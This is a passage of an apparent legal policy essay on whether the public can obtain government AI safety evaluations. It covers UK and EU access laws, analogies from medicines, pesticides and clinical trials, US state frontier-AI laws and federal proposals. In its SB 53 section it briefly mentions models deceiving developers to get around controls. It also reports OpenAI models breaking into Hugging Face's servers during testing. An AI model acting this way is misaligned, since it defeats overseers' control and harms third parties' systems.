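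Under section 27, any findings that CAISI supplied in confidence would probably stay secret. A general fear of offending the White House is a weaker ground for withholding, but the reported American request to hold models back would make it credible.

The department could claim that the report is policy material under section 35, since Narayan has declined to rule out a law on testing models before release. But a description of how a model behaved is mostly factual, and the Act favours disclosing facts. Section 36 fits drafts of the report better than the finished text.

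Section 41 would protect OpenAI's own documents and any passages that repeat them. UK AISI's scores are the institute's own work, but section 43 could still cover them if OpenAI gave the department evidence that release would damage its business. The journalist could reply that buyers and hospitals, for example, have an interest in knowing what a government tester found in a product they already use.

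The officials would then combine what remained of these objections, as the Supreme Court allows. The department would probably refuse to release any of the report at first. The Commissioner has sided with departments in several recent disputes over AI and technology companies, so the journalist might have to go to a tribunal to get the scores, the general method and the conclusions. Elsbury waited almost nine months between the Commissioner's decision and the tribunal's.

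A heavily redacted copy could still be informative. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, describes three tiers of testing, in which worrying results from quick automated tests lead to weeks of work by specialists. If the institute still works that way, the journalist could learn from the headings alone whether Astra's early results had worried the testers enough to bring in specialists.

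## Requests to the European Union's institutions

The European Union's right of access to documents is harder to remove than the UK's, because the member states wrote it into their treaties. Parliament could repeal the UK Freedom of Information Act with an ordinary vote. Article 15 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives EU citizens, residents of member states and businesses registered there access to documents of the EU's institutions and agencies. Article 42 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the right. Regulation 1049/2001 sets the conditions and covers every document an institution draws up or receives, as EU Monitor's *Public access to European Parliament, Council and Commission documents* explains.

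The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so requests for its evaluations go to the Commission. Requesters must give a name and postal address but no reason. They also need not be watchdogs, which the European Convention on Human Rights would require. Under internal rules adopted by the European Commission (2024), officials have 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more for a complex request. After a refusal, the requester can ask the Commission's Secretary-General to reconsider. If that fails, the requester can sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but cannot order a release.

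### Exceptions and presumptions

Under Article 4 of the regulation, officials must refuse access if release would undermine public security, defence, international relations or someone's privacy, however strong the public interest in disclosure. They must also refuse access if release would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The same public interest exception applies to internal deliberation, which officials can protect only from serious harm. They must release any part of a document that no exception covers.

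To refuse a request, officials normally have to read each document and explain what harm its release would do. For some classes of document, the EU's courts let them presume harm instead, under what is called a general presumption. These classes include the Commission's files on state subsidies and mergers, and ongoing investigations by the EU's anti-fraud office. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the rules for all these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and bind the Commission to confidentiality. The courts reasoned that a public right of access would defeat those rules. Requesters can try to rebut the presumption, but must do so without seeing the documents.

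In December 2024 the Commission wrote a list of presumptions into its internal rules. The list covers procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two recent laws on large technology companies, "and comparable administrative procedures". Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* notes that no court had recognised a presumption for either law. The environmental group ClientEarth has challenged the new rules in court, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). The list does not name the AI Act, but the Commission could easily call an AI Act procedure "comparable".

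### What the AI Office holds

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the office a safety report on each such model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *Article 91* (European Commission) also lets the Commission demand documentation of a developer's compliance.

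If those papers leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and model weights. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity, so the Commission may hold the only transcripts of the evaluation. There would be no negotiated testing agreement to request, because the Commission sets the terms of access in a formal decision.

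The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, one set about safety, security and independent evaluations and another, to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. The Commission has not published the names of the recipients of the safety questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

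The AI Office does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation yet. Neither a court nor the Ombudsman seems to have published a decision on a request for AI Act safety reports, incident reports or test results. For now, the likely outcome of such a request has to be inferred from cases about other products.

### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets, source code, inspections, investigations, national security and classified information.

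Officials must apply the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001, so the duty does not make everything the AI Office receives secret. In a dispute about the DSA, which has a similar duty of professional secrecy, the European Ombudsman concluded that neither the DSA nor Regulation 1049/2001 prevails over the other. A court would probably treat Article 78 as a reason to take the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations seriously, but would still ask whether one of them applied. Article 78 covers information that officials "obtain", a word that fits a developer's safety report much better than a score from the AI Office's own testing.

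Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose, and the European Commission applied the same provision to the outside experts it appoints. A requester who waits a year to ask for transcripts may therefore find that they have been deleted.

### Medicines

The medicines cases are the closest parallel to a request for the results of a finished AI evaluation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to release a clinical study report on PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine made by MSD. The agency had already authorised both products and had removed some passages from the reports. The companies argued that the whole of each report should be presumed confidential.

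The companies lost in both courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but may always choose to read the documents instead. A company that objects to release has to identify the passages and explain how disclosing them would harm it, and vague warnings about misuse are not enough. It has to do this before the agency decides, because judges consider only what the agency knew at the time.

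If the AI Office wanted to publish an evaluation, a developer such as OpenAI or Google would therefore find it hard to block the whole report. The developer would have to identify specific passages, such as a paragraph about its safeguards that a rival could copy. The ruling is less useful against an AI Office that wants to keep the report secret, because the EMA supported disclosure in that case.

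In a later case, the General Court upheld the EMA's decision to withhold detailed test results that BioNTech had supplied about its Covid-19 vaccine as a condition of provisional authorisation. The agency had released most of the data requested. The court read the unredacted documents and agreed that competitors could use the figures to save time and money, according to Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request*. The requester could not show what the public would learn about safety from the withheld results. An appeal is pending.

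By the same reasoning, the AI Office could more easily withhold a developer's account of how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests than a benchmark score. The same is true under the American exemption for business information.

### Glyphosate and the rule on emissions

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, partly on the basis of unpublished industry studies. Four members of the European Parliament asked for the studies so that other scientists could check the conclusion. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Case T-329/17* (2019), EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings from 75 studies but withheld the methods and the discussion of results to protect the companies that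 owned the studies. The four members sued over the 12 most important studies and won.

The case resembles a request for AI safety evaluations, since a public body had relied on unpublished tests that outsiders wanted to check. But the ruling may not extend to AI because it depends on a special rule in a 2006 regulation on environmental information. The rule presumes an overriding public interest in releasing information that relates to emissions into the environment, so a company's commercial interests cannot justify refusal. De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* notes that the presumption does not cover information about investigations.

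Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release into the environment was certain. The General Court held that the public was entitled to know what such emissions consisted of and how they could affect the environment, and this entitlement covered the cancer studies.

The presumption in favour of disclosing information on emissions does not cover what a chatbot writes. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, described emissions as the release of products or substances into the environment, and required the release to be actual or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve gas arguably concerns a possible release of nerve gas, but that release would depend on a criminal misusing the model, whereas spraying a field is a normal use of a pesticide. The presumption would also not apply if the AI Office had run the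 test as an investigation.

The special rule on emissions might cover records of generator exhaust or water discharged from the data centres that run the models. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which probably counts as environmental information even if it does not count as an emission. Officials must read the exceptions narrowly for such information, but disclosure is not automatic. None of this would give the public access to a test of a model's hacking ability. The EU's legislators could pass a similar presumption for AI safety results, but they did not include one in the AI Act.

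### The lie detector and the toy standards

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU paid for iBorderCtrl, a research project on an AI system that would question travellers through an animated border guard and scan their faces for signs of lying. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later sat in the European Parliament, asked the Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld most of them to protect the companies and universities involved.

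In 2021 the General Court partly agreed with Breyer. It held that the agency should have considered releasing passages about the ethics and legality of automated lie detection in general, since these did not belong to the consortium alone. But it let the agency withhold material about the system itself. The judges thought the participants' duty to publish their results would serve the public interest well enough while the system was still at the research stage. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

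*Breyer* is the only one of these cases about AI, but it is a weaker parallel than the medicines cases. The consortium was developing a prototype and wrote most of the documents, whereas the AI Office would be testing a product that millions of people may already use. A developer could cite *Breyer* before a model is released. Once the model is on sale, the argument that the public can wait for the results is much weaker, particularly because the AI Office has no general duty to publish its evaluations.

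The strongest ruling for public access concerned technical standards for toys. Public.Resource.Org and another non-profit asked the Commission for four standards that a private standards body had written. The Commission refused because the body sold copies and claimed copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits. It treated the standards as part of EU law because products that meet them are presumed to comply with that law, and it found an overriding public interest in letting people read the law.

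The ruling on the toy standards would not require disclosure of a report evaluating one model, because such a report is not law. But if the AI Office decided whether developers had complied by applying an unpublished set of thresholds to every model, a requester could argue for access to the thresholds on the ground that they served the same function as the toy standards. The argument would be stronger if meeting the thresholds gave developers a formal presumption of compliance.

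### A safety report that the Commission would not read

The Commission's treatment of files under the Digital Services Act is the best guide to how it would answer a request about an AI model. In September 2023 a journalist asked for the risk assessment that X, the social media company, had just sent to the Commission. The law required X to publish the assessment after an audit. The Commission refused the request. When the journalist asked it to reconsider, it relied on a general presumption against disclosure because it had since opened an investigation of X.

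In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), Teresa Anjinho found maladministration. She reasoned that X could not expect confidentiality for every part of a report it had to publish, and that the Commission should have read the document and consulted the company. She also rejected the Commission's argument that wanting to understand a platform's risks was a private interest, because people use such information to decide whether a service is safe and to argue about how to regulate it. The Commission did not accept her recommendation.

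Her reasoning about the public interest also applies to AI, but her main argument does not, because the AI Act does not require developers to publish their full safety reports. The code of practice calls only for published summaries, where these help to manage the risk. Developers therefore have more reason than X had to expect their reports to stay confidential.

The General Court has so far avoided the question. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked for internal papers about the Commission's decision to bring the company under the Digital Markets Act. In *Case T-433/24* (2026), the court upheld the Commission's refusal because ByteDance was suing over the same decision, and did not rule on whether the papers were also protected as part of an investigation.

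### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a Dublin newspaper asks the Commission for the AI Office's evaluation of a model that has been on sale in Europe for six months.

A request to the Commission can reach only documents that the Commission holds. Under its 2024 rules, it holds what officials have registered or what is stored in its own computer systems, so logs that an outside expert keeps might not qualify. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, is challenging the rules partly on this point, Agence Europe reported. Officials also need not register early drafts, and unregistered emails are deleted after six months. A newspaper seeking an evaluation should therefore ask promptly, and name the final report, the scores, the transcripts and the decision that set the terms of access.

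If the evaluation is still under way or has led to proceedings for a fine, the newspaper will almost certainly lose. Even the developer cannot see the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. After that, only the developer's outside lawyers and experts normally see the unredacted documents, and they must keep them secret. A court is unlikely to give the newspaper more access than the developer has.

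The newspaper has a better case if the AI Office has finished its evaluation and taken no action. I expect the Commission would still claim a general presumption, since its list does not limit DSA and "comparable" procedures to open cases. The newspaper could reply that the restricted access described above applies only to proceedings for a fine. An Article 92 evaluation can take place without such proceedings, and then there is no special system of access that a public request could undermine. That seems to me the best argument against a presumption, though the Commission would answer that Article 78 protects investigations whether or not they lead to a fine.

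If the presumption failed, officials would have to review the documents. They could withhold working attack code on public security grounds without weighing the public interest in disclosure. Descriptions of the developer's safeguards would probably stay secret as commercial information. The scores and main conclusions would be hard to withhold on that ground, because the developer would have to explain how a rival could profit from knowing them. Officials should be able to release the decision on access to the model once they have removed the technical details.

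Where the commercial or investigation exception applies, the newspaper has to prove an overriding public interest in disclosure. Batchelor failed because he argued for transparency in general terms, and because other companies' wish to understand the Commission's thinking was a private interest. The judges added that openness carries less weight in administrative cases than in lawmaking. The newspaper should instead identify who is at risk and what the public has not been told, for example that hospitals use the model and that its developer's published safety report omits a weakness the AI Office found. Its case would be stronger if the Commission had used its new power to keep a model off the market on provisional evidence, because the public would then be affected by a decision whose grounds it could not see.

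Enforcing the right takes a long time. The journalist who asked for X's report waited more than two and a half years for the Ombudsman's final decision and still did not get the full text from the Commission. A court can annul a refusal but cannot order the Commission to release the document, so the Commission then decides again. In May 2025 the New York Times won its case over text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. According to Agence Europe, the Commission responded by promising a new decision with "a more detailed explanation" of why it had not released them.

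## Laws that require safety results to be published

A legislature can settle most disputes over access before anyone makes a request by making a class of safety results public and listing the parts that may stay secret. Congress did this for chemicals in 1976, for pesticides in 1978 and for clinical trials in 2007. It has not done this for AI, although three states now require developers to publish some of their own results.

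### Chemicals and pesticides

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 generally bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from disclosing companies' confidential information about chemicals. The ban does not cover health and safety studies of a chemical that is on sale or that a company must test or report to the agency. If someone requests such a study under FOIA, the EPA may not withhold it under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. Companies can still protect passages that would reveal how they make a chemical or what proportions they use in a mixture.

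A similar clause for AI would remove the ground on which FlyersRights lost its case about the Boeing 737 MAX. Exemption 4 would no longer protect a developer's safety tests of a model already on sale, though it would still protect the developer's account of how it trained the model. The government could still withhold classified passages.

A company that wants to keep information about a chemical secret must claim confidentiality when it submits the information, and state that it has reason to expect substantial competitive harm from disclosure. The Supreme Court dropped that test from Exemption 4 in 2019, but Congress has kept it for chemicals. Many claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews them. If the EPA bans a chemical, the protection presumptively ends, and the manufacturer has 30 days to ask for it to continue. A similar rule for AI would have stopped the Commerce Department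 from treating company papers behind the June 2026 ban on Fable and Mythos as confidential by default.

The Act left unclear whether a chemical's name is part of the study. *CBI in TSCA Health and Safety Studies* (2018), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, argues that Congress meant to disclose information about a chemical's effects, not identities that are trade secrets. But a study of an unnamed chemical is of little use to the people who handle it, just as UK AISI's 2024 results for models it called "Red" and "Purple" did little to help anyone choosing a model. An AI statute would need to specify that the model's name is part of the result.

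The pesticide law makes more information public. A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and once it is registered, the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on it available to the public. The exceptions cover manufacturing processes and some details of the inert ingredients. The EPA can release even those if that is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, but it must first give the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can sue. If the danger is imminent, the EPA can shorten the notice to ten days.

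Congress separately limited competitors' access to the data and their use of it. The EPA may not knowingly give the data to anyone who works for a company that sells pesticides outside the United States, unless the company that submitted the data agrees. People who want to inspect the data must affirm that they will not pass it to such a company, and the EPA keeps a list of their names. For ten years, a competitor also cannot rely on another company's data to register its own product without permission, according to the U.S. Code.

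That last protection would help AI developers little, because a test of one model does not show whether another is safe. The signed affirmation is more promising, particularly for transcripts, which a government could show to researchers who promised not to pass them on. It would work badly for journalists, because a newspaper that put the transcripts online would make them available to every developer.

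A 1972 amendment let companies mark their submissions as trade secrets but did not define the term. Companies persuaded courts that it covered health and safety data, so the EPA could no longer disclose much of the evidence on which it registered pesticides. Congress responded in 1978 with the terms above, which list the information open to the public.

### Clinical trials

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsor of a clinical trial to register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and submit a summary of the results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The FDA can fine sponsors that do not comply. The maximum fine, adjusted for inflation, has reached $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. The law does not cover the earliest trials in people or purely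 observational studies.

Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked the whole registry in September 2019. They found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of them on time and 64 per cent in total, and the on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, reporting results on time for 31 per cent of the trials it sponsored.

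Compliance seems to have improved only slightly since. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 per cent of the studies very likely to be covered had no results, against 36 per cent in 2019, though the two analyses counted trials differently. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* likewise found no fines in the last five years.

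Even so, the law probably increased reporting. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46 per cent of 1,091 trials had summary results on the registry. The published figure for trials under a federal mandate is 77 per cent. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

A duty to publish AI evaluations would fall on a government body, and government sponsors have the worst record of complying with the clinical trials law. An AI statute would therefore need some means of enforcement other than one agency fining another.

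Registration may matter as much as the duty to report. DeVito and his colleagues could count the missing results only because sponsors had to list each trial. Nobody can count the missing results of AI evaluations this way, because NIST has reported a total of "more than 40" evaluations without naming them. A public register listing the model, testing body and dates for each evaluation would reveal little that helps an attacker, at least for models already on sale.

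### When the government has promised secrecy

The Constitution limits how a publication law can apply to data submitted before it passed. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides when it sued to stop the EPA from using and publishing the data under the 1978 rules. It relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It held that whether publishing them was a taking depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data.

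| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Is publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for material that the company and the EPA both considered a trade secret | Yes, if Monsanto had marked genuine trade secrets and received too little compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Safety data would be open | No |

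Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes leaks a crime, protected its earliest data. The majority replied that this general law does not guarantee companies confidentiality without an express promise. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell their products. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not block publication and could only sue for compensation afterwards.

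The trial judge thought that publishing the data served no purpose, because the public could already learn from EPA approval and the product label that a pesticide was safe. The U.S. Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much data should be disclosed, but added that publication can be "an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA". Publication can check CAISI's decisions in the same way.

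The testing agreements that officials sign now therefore affect how much it could cost the government to require publication later. If CAISI or the NSA expressly promises to keep a developer's technical material secret, and Congress later orders its release, the developer can claim compensation for any trade secret that loses its value and may also have a claim for breach of contract. A clause that reserves the government's right to publish its findings, and warns that the law may change, would avoid most of these claims. Congress could also apply a new duty only to models submitted after the law passes, which would sacrifice little because few models stay at the frontier for more than a year.

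The government's own scores are on safer ground than the developer's papers, because Monsanto's claim concerned data that Monsanto had produced.

Later cases have narrowed *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that made growers surrender part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that pesticides are hazardous. But in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients for possible publication, even though cigarettes are plainly dangerous. An AI law would be easier to defend if it covered the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and left out details of how the developer built the model.

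### Publishing findings and compelling speech

When CAISI publishes its own test of an OpenAI model, the government is not compelling OpenAI to speak. The company has no free-speech right to stop the government from publishing its own findings.

Congress can give companies a say in such reports by statute, and has done so for consumer goods. Under the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, before the Consumer Product Safety Commission releases information that would identify a manufacturer, it must notify the company, consider its comments and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. Consumer groups have long complained that this delays warnings about dangerous products. A deadline for the company's comments would solve most of that problem.

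A law that makes a developer publish its own safety results may conflict with the First Amendment, which also protects people from being forced to speak. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The government has much less leeway to make them disclose opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. A score on a hacking test looks much more like a fact about a product than a hate speech policy does, and a developer's account of which risks it considers catastrophic falls somewhere in between.

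The first big test concerns a different California law, which requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The outcome will matter to the safety laws because the case combines the objection from *Monsanto* with the First Amendment objection.

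### What three state laws make public

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as versions of one template. All three require developers to publish documents and to report other matters privately to the state, but none requires a government to publish its own evaluations.

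| | Public | Sent to the state | Public records law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; employees' reports | Exempts all three kinds of report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety protocols | Incident reports; registration details | General exemptions for trade secrets and safety apply at least |
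| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; audit results, within limits | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The Act amends the state's FOIA |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

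A summary published under SB 53 could show that CAISI had tested a model, if the developer counts CAISI as an outside evaluator, but not necessarily what CAISI found. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a government test before release does not trigger a report. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a nondisclosure clause in a testing agreement could override the developer's duty to publish. It is unclear whether the memoranda of understanding that CAISI has signed would count as contracts.

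SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to check the redactions, and because the company holds the full text, the public cannot get it through a records request. SB 53 also does not define "trade secret", the same omission that caused problems with the 1972 pesticide law.

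More sensitive material goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 2027 the office must write an annual anonymised report on incidents for the legislature and governor.

The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not come up in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026, so whether California was entitled to a report depends partly on what the test was designed to provoke.

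One provision of SB 53 could make government findings public. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If a developer described a model as safe after CAISI had told it otherwise, the state's attorney general could sue, and CAISI's findings would be important evidence. Members of the public cannot bring such a case.

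New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025 and amended in March 2026, requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the amendments added registration and reporting duties and a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), private companies must also name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them. New York's freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety, so a request for an incident report would face serious obstacles even without a special exemption.

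Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report a critical incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The bill-tracking site BillTrack50 notes that the law also amends the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, which lists the records that agencies can withhold. The amendment very probably allows agencies to withhold these incident reports from the public.

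Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the Act sets rules for publishing the results. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, not what its model can do, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

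### Federal proposals and a precedent at NIST

The best-known federal testing bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do little for public access. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it that September. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department, which would report its findings to the companies and supply evidence to Congress. The bill does not appear to require publication of the results. But because testing would be compulsory, developers could no longer bargain for secrecy in exchange for taking part.

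NIST already has a duty to publish its findings on building collapses. It may send a team to investigate a collapse, and the team must issue a public report within 90 days of finishing. The U.S. Code section *Disclosure of information* also requires the team to release the records it receives to anyone who requests them, unless FOIA or another exception protects them. The law was a response to the collapse of the World Trade Center, so Congress had sensitive material in mind too. An amendment that put CAISI's evaluations on similar terms would be short, and NIST already has experience working under such terms.

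### What a publication duty would have to settle

The one-year limit for publishing clinical trial results would be far too long for AI. A deadline counted from the model's release would work better. The American and British institutes published their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released it, which suggests that 30 or 60 days is realistic. The statute would also need a separate deadline for models that a company only uses internally, or officials could keep those results secret indefinitely.

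The pesticide law's list of objectives, methods, results and significance is a good start for the minimum content that agencies should publish. For an AI evaluation, this would mean the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the scores and any action that officials took. The published results could omit test questions still in use, working attack code and the developer's engineering details. For a classified benchmark, Congress could require an unclassified summary, as it required publication of the total intelligence budget in 2007.

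Unrepaired weaknesses in AI models are a harder case for publication, because the chemical and pesticide laws treat danger as a reason to disclose sooner. Disclosure lets people avoid a toxic pesticide or a model with a hole in its safeguards, but it also lets people go looking for the hole. Software security researchers have a workable compromise, which is to tell the company first and publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearinghouse for software flaws, normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team gives companies 90 days to issue a fix.

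A fixed limit on how long a company can withhold results about a weakness puts pressure on it to repair the weakness, whereas an open-ended exception rewards delay. Sponsors of clinical trials can get certificates that delay reporting, for instance while a new drug awaits approval. DeVito and his colleagues found 666 trials with such certificates, in addition to 4,209 whose results were due. An AI law could use similar certificates if each one expired and appeared on the public register. For open models, which nobody can repair after release, officials could publish the score at once and withhold the method of attack.

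Someone also has to review the redactions. California lets the developer decide what to redact, though the developer has the most to hide. The pesticide law leaves that decision to the agency and lets the company sue, which works when the agency wants to publish. CAISI may not want to, for instance when a report embarrasses the administration or an American developer. An official outside the Commerce Department with a security clearance and a short deadline would be a better judge, particularly if the redacted text became public when the official missed the deadline.

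Whether anyone could enforce a duty to publish would depend partly on its wording. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a law requires, but not to do a vague task better. A judge could enforce "publish within 60 days of release," but not the instruction in Trump's executive order to share assessments "as appropriate." A plaintiff would also need standing. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a group of voters to sue because they could not get information about a lobbying group's donors and spending that, on their reading of the law, had to be public. The Court counted this as an injury because the information would have helped them judge candidates for office. If Congress ordered the publication of AI evaluations, a voter who wanted to judge how officials had handled a dangerous model could make much the same claim.
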